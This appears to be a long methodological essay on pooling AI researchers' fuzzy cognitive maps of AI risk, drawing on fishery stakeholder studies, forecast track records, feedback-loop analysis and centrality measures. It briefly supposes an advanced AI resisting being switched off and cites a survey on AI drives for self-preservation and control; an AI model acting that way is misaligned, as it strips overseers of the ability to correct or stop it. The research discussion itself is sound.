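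Osoba and Kosko use the law of large numbers to argue that, as a sample of maps grows, its average converges on the average map of the population the experts come from. For AI safety researchers, that would be the average belief of the field, which could be wrong. The convergence also requires something like a random sample. If most of the people who accept an invitation come from one fellowship programme, adding more of them brings the average closer to what that programme's members believe.

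In *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps and Neutrosophic Cognitive Maps*, a textbook that draws on Kosko's work, Kandasamy and Smarandache go further and claim that the knowledge becomes more reliable as the number of experts grows. They also warn that a map records an expert's ignorance or prejudice as readily as knowledge. The law of large numbers doesn't solve this problem, because averaging can't remove a prejudice that all the experts share.

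Osoba and Kosko prefer to ask experts only for the sign of each causal link, and would estimate its strength by averaging many experts' maps. But suppose 70 of 100 researchers draw a positive arrow from Racing to Capability and the other 30 draw none. The average is +0.7 even if all 70 think the effect is tiny. It measures how many researchers believe in the link, and would match the strength of the effect only if the share of experts who drew an arrow rose in proportion to that strength.

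The premise that errors centre on zero also fails because weights can't exceed 1. If the true weight of an arrow is +1, every error is an underestimate. Forgotten and reversed arrows also pull the average towards zero. In the stroke experiment by Adigun and colleagues, an arrow with a true weight of +0.6 would keep that weight for about 80% of the synthetic experts, flip to −0.6 for 10% and disappear for 10%, so their average approaches 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42. (This leaves out the experiment's other random noise, which averages to zero.) The average of a million such experts would still understate every arrow's weight by 30%, although nearly all the signs would be right.

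### What an average does guarantee

A weaker claim holds even if the researchers' errors are correlated and lean in one direction. For any arrow,

(pooled weight − true weight)² = average of the researchers' squared errors − variance of their weights

Since a variance is never negative, the pooled weight's squared error is no larger than the researchers' average squared error. For example, the three imaginary researchers weighted the arrow from Safeguards to Risk at −0.6, 0 and −0.9 (counting Researcher 2's blank as zero), so the pooled weight is −0.5. If the true weight is −0.9, the researchers' squared errors are 0.09, 0.81 and 0, which average 0.30, while the pooled weight's squared error is 0.16.

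Using the pooled weight is therefore safer than picking a researcher at random. But in this case, two of the three researchers were more accurate than the pool. Researcher 3 was exactly right and Researcher 1 was off by 0.3, while the pooled weight was off by 0.4.

The guarantee also covers only single arrows, and it can fail for effects calculated from the whole map. Suppose two more researchers agree that a full-scale rise in capability raises risk by 0.64, and each draws the effect as a path of two +0.8 arrows (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). One thinks the whole effect runs through criminals misusing AI, and the other thinks it runs through people losing control of AI systems. Each of the four arrows appears in only one map, so averaging the maps reduces it to +0.4, and the total effect becomes 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the two researchers are right about the total, the pooled map is less accurate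 than either of theirs.

Averaging only over those who drew each arrow has the opposite problem. All four arrows stay at +0.8, so the total effect is 1.28, which the clipped-linear function cuts to 1. Whether pooling improves a map's predictions therefore has to be tested empirically.

### Pike in Germany

The most relevant test is *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2020), a study set in Lower Saxony, in north-west Germany, where angling clubs manage their own lakes and stretches of river. The lead author's dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), reprints the paper with its methods and detailed scores.

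The team collected maps of what affects pike populations from 218 people: 135 ordinary anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers. Everyone received the same cards, with concepts such as spawning grounds, cormorants and angling pressure, plus blank cards to add their own. The final list had 19 concepts. Seventeen fisheries scientists also drew maps, and the team used their average as the reference.

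The team first averaged all 218 maps at once. They then averaged the maps within each of the three roles and tried different ways of combining the three group maps. Taking the median weight for each arrow worked best. Both methods averaged an arrow's weight over only the people who had drawn it.

They compared each result with the scientists' map on structure and on behaviour, meaning how the map responded to 10,000 random what-if scenarios. Errors are scaled so that the worst map in the comparison has an error of 1. The overall score is one minus the average of the two errors.

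| How the team pooled the maps | Structure error | Behaviour error | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 218 maps | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Mean of the three group maps | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Weighted mean of the group maps | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Geometric mean of the group maps | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Median of the group maps | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The median map also matched the scientists' map more closely than any single role's map did. Of the strong arrows that appeared in either the median map or the scientists' map, about 70% appeared in both, compared with 53% to 63% for the single-role maps and about 30% for a pool of randomly generated maps. On one measure of structure, the pooled maps were closer to the scientists' map than most individual participants' maps were. This is direct evidence for pooling, but it doesn't cover how the maps behave when run. In those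 runs, even the best pooled map had a fairly large error.

When the team averaged everyone's maps at once, large samples were less accurate than smaller ones, contrary to what the law of large numbers would suggest. Accuracy improved with sample size only when the team pooled the maps by role first.

Aminpour and colleagues attribute this to social influence. Anglers talk to each other and read the same magazines, so they share biases, which build up as more anglers join the sample. This is plausible, but the team didn't measure who influenced whom, and at least two other explanations fit the result.

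One is how the methods treat blanks. Averaging only over the people who drew an arrow leaves one angler's mistaken arrow at full strength, so a larger sample collects more mistaken arrows. Combining group maps weakens or removes arrows that appear in only one group. The median, for instance, drops an arrow that two of the three groups left out. None of the five methods counted every blank as a zero, so nobody knows whether a plain average over all 218 people would have done just as well.

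The other explanation is that pooling by role gives more weight to expertise. In a single average, the 31 fisheries managers have at most 14% of the weight if everyone draws the arrow. Pooling by role gives them the same weight as the anglers, and the managers knew more about the subject. Of the managers, 85% had trained as fisheries managers, compared with 7% of the anglers. When the team gave the managers' map a weight of 0.6 and the anglers' map 0.1, the score rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.59.

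The scientists' map used as the reference is also a set of opinions. Aminpour and colleagues acknowledge that it may be imperfect, but argue that its flaws affect all the maps equally. That isn't quite right, because participants score higher when they share a mistake with the scientists. Some shared mistakes are likely, since 89% of the anglers had taken a course for the state angling exam, which includes aquatic ecology.

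### Striped bass and later tests

The same research group next studied striped bass in Massachusetts. In *The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2021), participants drew maps online using five required concepts and any others they wanted to add. An earlier version, in Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, covers 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers. The team again averaged the maps within each role and took the median across roles.

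Eight scientists then rated the four pooled maps on a seven-point scale without knowing whose they were. After the team converted the ratings to percentages, the results were as follows:

| Pooled map | Structure | Behaviour in six scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All three roles | 65% | 75% |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |

These percentages are average ratings, not the share of arrows that were right. The scientists also judged that about 20% of the mixed map's concepts were unnecessary or missing, compared with 32% to 55% for the other maps.

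The blind rating is a strength, but some raters came from the same organisations as the managers, including the state's marine fisheries division, which may partly explain why the managers' map came second. The raters never saw individual maps, so the study tests whether mixed groups do better than uniform ones, not whether pooling does better than a good individual.

The published version adds a test that relies less on raters' opinions. Aminpour and colleagues generated virtual groups at random from the participants' data and compared each group's pooled map with an existing fisheries management model. The more diverse groups again did better.

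Nobody seems to have independently repeated either causal-map study. A related study by Jones and colleagues pooled ratings instead of maps, using a survey in which 210 anglers and guides rated the quality of bonefish fishing in South Florida at several dates between 1975 and 2015. Random subsets of 66 people came within about 3% of the full group's average, and subsets of 20 came within about 7%. This suggests that a study doesn't need hundreds of people to find out what a crowd thinks. But Jones and colleagues used the crowd's own average as the right answer, so these figures can't show that the crowd was right. They do mention earlier work that found similar trends in other data.

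The wider evidence on diversity is less favourable than the fishery results. *The Diversity Gap*, a review in a psychology journal, reports that quantitative studies sometimes find that diversity improves a group's knowledge, but often find no effect or a negative one.

### Errors that AI researchers share

Pike are much easier to learn about than AI catastrophes. Anglers can watch what happens after a club restocks its lake, and because they fish in different places, each has some evidence that the others lack. Scientists also have decades of field research on pike. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and the experts who would supply a reference map are the same people whose maps need checking. The pike study also gave everyone a standard list of concepts, and Aminpour and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings would apply where people seriously dispute what belongs on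 the list, as AI researchers do.

AI researchers also read many of the same papers and forums, so their errors are probably correlated. If each researcher's error has a standard deviation *s*, and any two researchers' errors have a correlation *r*, the average of *n* researchers has an error with a standard deviation of

*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*)

If *s* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.3, averaging 100 researchers' estimates leaves a typical error of 0.22, about the same as averaging three estimates with independent errors. If all 100 errors were independent, the typical error would be 0.04. Averaging 1,000 researchers' estimates at the same *r* still leaves 0.22.

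The 0.3 is invented, and for most arrows in a map of AI risk nobody could measure the real figure. Measuring it would require knowing the true weights, because two maps may be similar due to either a shared error or a shared insight.

Forecasts of AI progress provide some evidence, because their outcomes are now known. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and they did so slightly.

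In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Surveying many researchers and taking the median did not prevent an error of nearly three decades, because most of them were wrong in the same direction.

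Todd made similar mistakes. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI had reached 94% by September. One reason Todd gives is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters reasoned the same way from the same public data, their errors would be correlated even if they never spoke to each other.

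The direction of the error varies by group and question. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Averaging the scenario's forecasts with the superforecasters' would have cancelled some of the error on both sides. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

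This gives some support to grouping researchers before pooling their maps, as in the fishery studies. In a study of 80 company employees, 15 academics and 5 policy specialists, a plain average would give the policy specialists 5% of the weight, while averaging the three group averages equally would give them a third. Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021) found that groups with a wider mix of social roles also had more varied maps of a fishery, so a researcher's job may be a useful guide to their beliefs. But the analyst's choice of groups can change the result, so it would be best to choose them before seeing any maps.

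Todd's scores are for forecasts, not causal maps. Many of the misses may have a single cause, since one unexpected jump in AI ability can raise several test scores at once. A bad forecast also doesn't show which part of the forecaster's causal model was wrong. Someone who expected slow progress may have given the arrow from investment to capability too small a weight, left out the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, or started from outdated information.

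The scores show that large groups of AI experts can be wrong in the same direction about their own subject. If all three imaginary researchers set the arrow from Racing to Capability 0.2 too low, the pooled weight is also 0.2 too low, as it would be with 3,000 researchers who made the same error. Forecasters of AI progress can learn from their misses, and Todd reports making more accurate predictions after correcting two mistakes. But people who underestimate the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe may not get the chance to learn from their mistake.

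### Arrows that someone could score now

Some arrows concern things that are already happening. A map of AI risk might, for example, contain arrows from racing to spending on safety, from regulation to spending on safety, and from regulation to racing. Nobody appears to have scored arrows like these, but a study could do it in four steps:

1. Choose a measure for each concept before anyone draws a map. Racing could be the average time between major releases by the leading companies, and safety spending could be the share of their research staff who work on safety.
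2. Turn each arrow into a conditional forecast with a date, such as "If the time between releases halves within two years, the share of staff working on safety will fall by a quarter."
3. Once the date has passed, score the forecasts whose conditions came true, first on direction and then on size.
4. Compare the pooled map's score with those of the individual researchers, of a forecast that nothing changes, and of randomly generated maps.

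The random maps matter because a score can look good by chance. In the pike study, a pool of random maps matched about 30% of the strong arrows.

Isolating the cause is the hardest part. If companies race harder and also hire more safety staff, both changes may come from a surge in investment, so a map that shows racing reducing safety spending could still be right. A new law that covered only some companies would give a cleaner test, since an analyst could compare the two groups before and after it took effect. Companies would also have to disclose their safety spending consistently.

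The researchers should also agree in advance on how to combine the scores. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they grouped their predictions by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately. A map with ten arrows into Capability and one into Regulation would have the same problem, because a single surprise about capability could decide most of its score.

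A quicker test would be to extract maps from papers from 2020, pool them, and compare the result with what has happened since. The extraction would need human coders or careful checks, because a current language model's training data covers later events, and the model might draw arrows that the researchers didn't have in mind.

None of these tests would check the arrows that lead into the catastrophe. Good scores on other arrows are weak evidence that these are accurate, because a group that correctly predicts how companies respond to a new law may have no special insight into whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off.

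## What graph indices and feedback loops show

An analyst can study the structure of a pooled map of AI risk even though nobody can yet check most of the map against events. Adding up the strengths of each concept's links shows which concepts are most strongly connected. Finding the feedback loops takes more work, and a pooled map may contain loops that none of the researchers drew.

### Density, degree and centrality

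*Density* is the share of possible arrows that a map contains. The three researchers' pooled map, averaged over everyone, has 6 of 20 possible arrows, so its density is 0.3. A concept's *outdegree* is the sum of the weights on its outgoing arrows, ignoring their signs. Its *indegree* is the same sum for its incoming arrows, and its *centrality* is its outdegree plus its indegree.

Analysts also sort concepts into three classes. A *driver* has only outgoing arrows, a *receiver* has only incoming ones, and an *ordinary* concept has both.

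| Concept | Outdegree | Indegree | Centrality | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Ordinary |
| Risk | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Ordinary |
| Racing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Ordinary |
| Safeguards | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Driver |
| Regulation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Ordinary |

Özesmi used these measures to compare groups in the delta. Villagers' maps averaged 9.3 drivers, and those of officials and NGO staff averaged 4.8. Özesmi concludes that villagers face many forces they cannot control, such as fuel prices and government subsidies. That is plausible, but the villagers' most common drivers also included pesticide use, which farmers do control. A driver may just be a concept whose causes the person didn't draw.

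Density is also easy to misread. The villagers' maps were less than half as dense as the others (0.065 against 0.164), although both groups drew about 30 arrows per map. The villagers had listed more concepts, which increases the number of possible arrows. Özesmi cautions that such figures depend on the interviewer's skill and the length of the interview, so comparing them across studies may be wrong.

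In one of the closest parallels to pooling AI researchers' maps, *A Cognitive Model of an Epistemic Community* calculated the indices of eight scientists' maps of shallow lakes before combining the maps. That order makes sense because pooling can distort the indices.

In the example, Researchers 1 and 3 both drew an arrow from Capability to Safeguards, but their weights of −0.6 and +0.6 cancel out when the maps are pooled. The pooled map therefore makes Safeguards a driver, a concept that nothing else on the map affects. The centrality of Safeguards is 1.2 on Researcher 1's map, zero on Researcher 2's and 1.5 on Researcher 3's, where it is the most central concept. The average is 0.9, but the pooled map shows 0.5. Capability loses centrality for the same reason, with 1.2 on the pooled map against an average of 1.6. An analyst can avoid this distortion by averaging the researchers' individual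 indices.

### Tracing loops

Centrality can't reveal loops because it ignores the signs and directions of the arrows. If the pooled arrow from Regulation to Racing changed from −0.2 to +0.2, a balancing loop would become a reinforcing one, and if the arrow ran from Racing to Regulation instead, the loop would disappear. Every centrality would stay the same in both cases.

To find loops, the analyst starts at a concept and follows the arrows until they lead back to it, without passing through any other concept twice. Multiplying the weights along the way gives the loop's sign and strength. The pooled map has two loops, and each also appears on one researcher's own map:

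| Loop | Product on the researcher's own map | Product on the pooled map |
|---|---|---|
| Racing → Capability → Racing | +0.48 (Researcher 1) | +0.12 |
| Racing → Capability → Risk → Regulation → Racing | −0.13 (Researcher 2) | −0.0096 |

With the clipped-linear function, a loop's product *p* shows how much of a change returns after one trip around the loop, as long as no value hits its limit. If *p* is between −1 and 1 and there are no other loops, a steady push on a concept in the loop is eventually multiplied by 1 / (1 − *p*). For Researcher 1, this is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, which is why the loop nearly doubled the effect on Risk. The same loop in the pooled map multiplies a push by only about 1.14.

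Averaging weakens the longer, balancing loop much more than the reinforcing loop. The reinforcing loop keeps a quarter of its strength, while the balancing loop keeps less than a thirteenth. Each arrow that only one of the three researchers drew loses two-thirds of its weight, and these losses multiply around the loop. If Researcher 2 had added public concern between Risk and Regulation, with two weights that still multiplied to +0.6, the loop would be just as strong on Researcher 2's own map, but its pooled product would shrink by another two-thirds, to −0.0032.

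This could bias a pooled map of AI risk. A race can reinforce itself in two steps, since competition speeds up progress and progress intensifies competition. Society's response may take many more steps, from an incident through press coverage and public concern to a law and its enforcement. Unless most of the researchers draw every step, averaging will make the corrective loops look weaker, relative to the dangerous ones, than the researchers believe they are. The analyst should therefore also report each loop's strength on the individual maps.

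### Loops that nobody drew

Pooling can also create new loops. None of the three researchers drew the whole path Racing → Capability → Safeguards → Risk → Regulation → Racing. Researchers 1 and 3 each drew the part from Racing to Risk, and Researcher 2 drew the part from Risk back to Racing. Whether the path forms a loop, and of which kind, depends on whose maps the analyst pools:

| Maps pooled | Capability → Safeguards | Product around the path | Result |
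|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers 2 and 3 | +0.3 | +0.006 | Reinforcing loop |
| Researchers 1 and 2 | −0.3 | −0.006 | Balancing loop |
| All three | 0 | 0 | No loop |

In the first case, racing makes AI more capable, which improves safeguards and lowers risk, so governments relax their rules and developers race harder. In the second, more capable AI weakens safeguards and raises risk, so governments respond with rules that slow the race. When all three maps are pooled, weights of opposite sign on the arrow from Capability to Safeguards cancel exactly, and the loop disappears. If Researcher 3 had given this arrow +0.5 instead of +0.6, the three-way pool would contain a very weak balancing loop.

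In larger maps, many loops could appear by chance. A map with 19 concepts and arrows placed at random between 8% of the possible pairs, close to the delta average, would have about one loop of five arrows on average. Tripling the density multiplies the expected number by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, to about 220. Pooled maps tend to be denser than individual ones because different people draw different arrows. Real arrows aren't random, but an analyst could shuffle each person's arrows, pool the shuffled maps, and check whether the real pooled map has more loops.

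Still, some new loops may be real discoveries. Olazabal, Chiabai and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of new knowledge for climate change adaptation*, interviewed people from different fields about heatwaves in Madrid and pooled their maps. No participant supplied more than 26% of the pooled concepts or 13% of the connections. Olazabal and colleagues argue that combining such maps produces new knowledge. If each person knows only part of a system, a loop that crosses several fields could exist without anyone seeing all of it.

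The 13% doesn't show how much of the combined map is right, though, because people who misunderstood each other's terms would also supply different connections. Olazabal, Neumann and colleagues (2018) warn in *Transparency and Reproducibility in Participatory Systems Modelling*, a companion paper on the same interviews, that interviewees may understand the elements of a map differently and that analysts may add their own biases.

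A new loop needs checking wherever one person's arrow meets another's. In the loop from Researchers 2 and 3, the arrows meet at Risk, which Researcher 3 used to mean the actual danger and Researcher 2 used to mean the danger that governments perceive. If the analyst splits Risk into these two concepts, safeguards affect only actual risk and regulation responds only to perceived risk, so the new loop breaks. Researcher 2's own loop survives because it uses perceived risk throughout.

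The new loop would return if the researchers agreed to add an arrow from actual to perceived risk, so even if the original loop was an artifact, it gave a good reason to ask them whether that arrow belongs in the map.

The reinforcing version also requires governments to relax their rules when AI becomes safer, which Researcher 2 may not believe. The balancing version has better support because it only requires governments to add rules when the danger grows, as Researcher 2 expects. A new loop should count as a discovery only if the people whose arrows it joins mean the same thing by the shared concept, have the same circumstances in mind, and accept the whole path once they hear it.

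### Loops in writing on structural AI risk

Some writers have long argued that AI's dangers come partly from competition and incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who study only accidents and misuse tend to see just the last step in a long causal chain. Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking system off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

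On a map, this would be a negative arrow from Racing to Safeguards. None of the three imaginary researchers drew one, and pooling cannot add an arrow that everyone left out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend that social scientists and historians join the technical experts who study AI risk. Such a group might well draw the missing arrow, and its members' maps would be more likely to contain different parts of a real loop.

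Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, makes "deleterious feedback loops" one of three categories of structural risk. In Kilian's main example, companies release AI systems sooner and may cut corners on safety to stay ahead of competitors. Governments invest more in AI for national security, which intensifies the commercial race. Distrust between states then leads to more investment and more risk-taking. The paper also has a signed diagram with two reinforcing loops, one about the information people rely on and one about imbalances of power.

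The pooled map's loop between Racing and Capability captures part of Kilian's account. But Kilian describes a race between companies and a race between states, each driving the other. Merging concepts can hide loops as well as create them, and a map with a single Racing concept can't show this one because it treats the two races as one.

Kilian also questions whether regulation slows the race, arguing that US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips led to a black market and sped up China's own chip-making. This suggests a positive arrow from Regulation to Racing, which would turn Researcher 2's balancing loop into a reinforcing one. However, Researcher 2 meant binding rules for developers, not trade restrictions on a rival country. The analyst should give export controls their own concept, because averaging the two arrows would suggest a disagreement that may not exist.

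Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, gives a more general reason to doubt that rules work as intended, which is that companies adapt. For example, they split up or relabel products to stay below regulatory thresholds, or move work to another jurisdiction. On Researcher 2's map, a full-scale rise in Regulation lowers Capability by 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) by slowing the race. If regulation also increased development beyond the rules' reach, and that development raised Capability, weights of +0.6 on both arrows would cancel this reduction exactly. Paz's argument concerns complex systems in general and doesn't establish how large this second effect is.

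This literature gives little idea of how common balancing loops are, because researchers are mainly looking for dangerous loops. For example, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) mentions both accelerating and stabilising loops but concentrates on how problems compound when people rely on AI tools to make difficult decisions.

The number of loops in a pooled map may also depend on which kind of catastrophe its contributors expect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller disruptions that reinforce each other until society collapses. Researchers who expect the first would probably draw a short chain of causes, while those who expect the second would draw many loops. A pooled map might therefore have many loops only because more of the second group took part.

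### Is a central concept a good place to intervene?

Analysts often treat the most central concepts as the most important ones. Obiedat, Samarasinghe and Strickert use "importance" as another name for centrality and say this measure helps decision makers analyse their maps. *Quantifying a Systems Map* (McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016) analyses a community's diagram of the causes of childhood obesity and suggests that its central drivers could reveal leverage points, places where a small change has a large effect. *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* (Crielaard, Quax and colleagues, 2023) found 29 papers that used network measures to look for leverage points in such diagrams, 22 published since 2021.

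The worked example offers a simple test. The analyst gives each concept in turn a steady push of 0.5, up or down, and sees how far Risk moves under the clipped-linear function:

| Intervention | Centrality of the concept | Change in Risk, pooled map | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise Safeguards | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Lower Capability | 1.2 | −0.22 | −0.92 | −0.27 | +0.27 |
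| Lower Racing | 1.0 | −0.13 | −0.74 | −0.16 | +0.11 |
| Raise Regulation | 0.4 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

On the pooled map, Safeguards affects Risk the most, although its centrality is less than half of Capability's. Centrality counts all of a concept's arrows, including those that have little to do with Risk. It also counts incoming arrows, which show how much other concepts affect the one being measured. Risk is the second most central concept, mainly because so much affects it, but nobody can intervene on it directly.

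Centrality also can't show whether to raise or lower a concept, as Crielaard and colleagues point out. Capability is the most central concept, but slowing it reduces Risk on the first two researchers' maps and increases Risk on the third's. Raising Safeguards reduces Risk on two maps and has no effect on the other.

A larger test had similar results. Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, generated random causal networks of 10 to 50 variables and simulated data from them. They estimated an undirected network from each dataset and picked its most central variable. In most cases, this identified the variable with the greatest causal influence no more often than chance. Eigenvector centrality, which gives more credit for links to variables that are themselves central, was an exception.

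This is only indirect evidence about fuzzy cognitive maps. The networks had no loops, and the estimated versions had lost the directions of the arrows, which a fuzzy map records. But adding indegree to outdegree also discards direction. Outdegree alone would be a better guide, although it measures a concept's direct effects on any other concept, not its total effect on Risk.

In *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems*, Moschoyiannis, Elia and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest set of concepts that someone would need to control from outside to steer the whole map of the bio-based economy around the Humber. To find such a set, a program selects as many arrows as possible, with no two starting at the same concept and no two ending at the same concept. Any concept that no selected arrow points to needs direct control. The method uses only the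 map's structure, so it doesn't require an update function.

On the pooled map of AI risk, this method selects only Safeguards, again because the arrows from Capability to Safeguards cancelled out. If a small weight remained on that arrow, positive or negative, the loop that nobody drew would pass through all five concepts, and controlling any one of them would be enough. The method also ignores the strength of the arrows, so a concept that controls the whole map in theory might have almost no effect in practice.

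Moschoyiannis and colleagues also note that some concepts are much harder to control than others. People around the Humber can't do much about the price of fossil fuels or international instability. A government that wants to reduce AI risk can pass a law, but it can't directly decide how hard developers compete. Regulation might therefore be its best option despite having a small effect on the map.

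### How easily the ranking changes

A centrality ranking may not be reliable even as a description of the map. *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors* (2017) introduced errors into random networks of 100 nodes. Degree, which counts a node's links, was the most robust measure, but the errors still severely reduced reliability. *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs* (2014) slightly changed some of the weights in random networks. For every measure, the largest changes in the rankings grew with network size. They grew fastest for betweenness, which counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. Searches found no similar study of fuzzy cognitive maps, though one may exist.

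Neither study tests what happens when the analyst draws the same system differently. Crielaard and colleagues compared five defensible versions of a diagram about body weight and social norms. The betweenness rankings changed from version to version, as did most rankings for closeness, which measures how short a factor's paths to the others are. Adding intermediate steps moved an individual's body mass index above the group's norm in the rankings, which would favor helping individuals change their diets over a campaign aimed at the whole community.

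Crielaard and colleagues suggest that adding weights might make such rankings more consistent. In the example, the ranking by summed weights still changes with the analyst's choices:

| Concept | Average over all three | Average over those who drew each arrow | Public concern added | Risk split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | **1.2** | 1.8 | 1.2 | **1.2** |
| Risk | 1.1 | **1.95** | **1.3** | 0.7 (actual), 0.4 (perceived) |
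| Racing | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safeguards | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regulation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The third column shows what the figures would be if the researchers agreed, after pooling, to put public concern between Risk and Regulation, with weights of +0.4 and +0.5. These multiply to the original +0.2, so Risk would have the same total effect on Regulation as before. Yet Risk would become the most central concept, and Regulation would become more central than Safeguards.

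Small changes in the weights can also change the rankings. If Researcher 1 had called the effect of Safeguards on Risk "strong" (−0.9) instead of "medium" (−0.6), Risk would have tied with Capability in the first column. Capability and Racing rank above Safeguards in all four versions, but even this stable ranking is a poor guide to action, since Safeguards had the largest effect on Risk in the first version. To find good interventions, an analyst should raise or lower each concept on every defensible version of the map, under several update functions, and look for changes that lower Risk in every case.

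## Which disagreements a pooled map keeps and which it loses

Analysts can use a pooled map as a model of AI risk to test interventions, but many readers will also take it as a summary of what researchers think. A map can work as a model and still mislead those readers about researchers' views. Two of the three researchers drew an arrow from Capability to Safeguards, yet Capability has no effect on Safeguards in their pooled map. Someone who saw only the pooled map would conclude that none of them expects AI progress to affect the measures that keep AI under control.

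### A test of faithfulness

A pooled map is *faithful* if a reader could tell from it what the main camps believe and where they disagree, even if the reader couldn't reconstruct every individual map. In the example, the reader should be able to see that some researchers expect more capable AI to weaken safeguards, that others expect it to strengthen them, and that this is a large part of why they disagree about risk.

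Some pooled maps don't have to pass this test. Schuerkamp and colleagues distinguish physical systems from social and environmental ones. They treat participants' answers about physical systems as noisy approximations of a measurable truth, and answers about social and environmental systems as perspectives or preferences. If disagreement is noise, averaging is supposed to remove it. Osoba and Kosko point out that averaging can only reduce the variance among experts' maps, which is what an engineer would want.

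AI risk falls somewhere between the two. More capable AI either would weaken safeguards or wouldn't, so at least one of Researchers 1 and 3 is wrong if they mean the same thing by "safeguards". But nobody can measure the effect yet, so nobody knows whose answer is wrong. Averaging the two answers leaves the question open and makes the field look more certain than it is. Adigun and colleagues describe a mixture of experts' maps as a type of working consensus, but here neither of the researchers who drew the arrow would accept the result.

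### Six kinds of disagreement

Researchers can disagree about an arrow's sign, its strength or whether it exists, and about what a concept means. They can also disagree about what will happen and what matters. The table shows how averaging the three researchers' maps affects each kind of disagreement. The last two rows use invented cases, because nobody asked the three researchers about forecasts or values.

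| Disagreement about | Example | What the pooled map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Capability → Safeguards is −0.6 for Researcher 1 and +0.6 for Researcher 3 | No arrow |
| Strength | Safeguards → Risk is −0.6 for Researcher 1 and −0.9 for Researcher 3 | −0.5, weaker than either answer because Researcher 2's blank counts as zero |
| Presence of an arrow | Only Researcher 2 drew Risk → Regulation, at +0.6 | +0.2, which looks like a weak effect |
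| Meaning of a concept | "Risk" is the actual danger for two researchers and the perceived danger for the other | One concept with both sets of arrows |
| Forecasts | One researcher expects AI to surpass people at everything by 2030, another not this century | Nothing |
| Values | One researcher would accept more risk for faster medical progress, another would not | Nothing |

Averaging can hide disagreement about a link's sign. Weights of −0.6, 0 and +0.6 average to 0, just as they would if nobody had seen a link. Reporting the standard deviation as well would separate the two cases, since it is 0.49 in the first and 0 in the second.

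Kandasamy and Smarandache list this kind of cancellation as a disadvantage of combined maps and say it is easily overcome if every entry is 0 or 1. In the example, that would give (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The link would be visible again, but a map without negative weights can't show that the researchers disagree about the link's sign.

Averaging does the least harm when researchers disagree about the strength of an arrow, provided their answers are fairly close together. A modest difference between two researchers may just be noise. But if half of a panel gives an arrow +0.1 and the other half gives it +0.9, the mean is +0.5, which nobody on the panel chose.

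A researcher may omit an arrow because she has never come across the idea behind it. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the theory that advanced AIs would tend to pursue common sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 14% agreed with the claim without really knowing the theory (63 + 51 − 100). Some of them might leave the arrow out of a freehand map but draw it if an interviewer asked about it.

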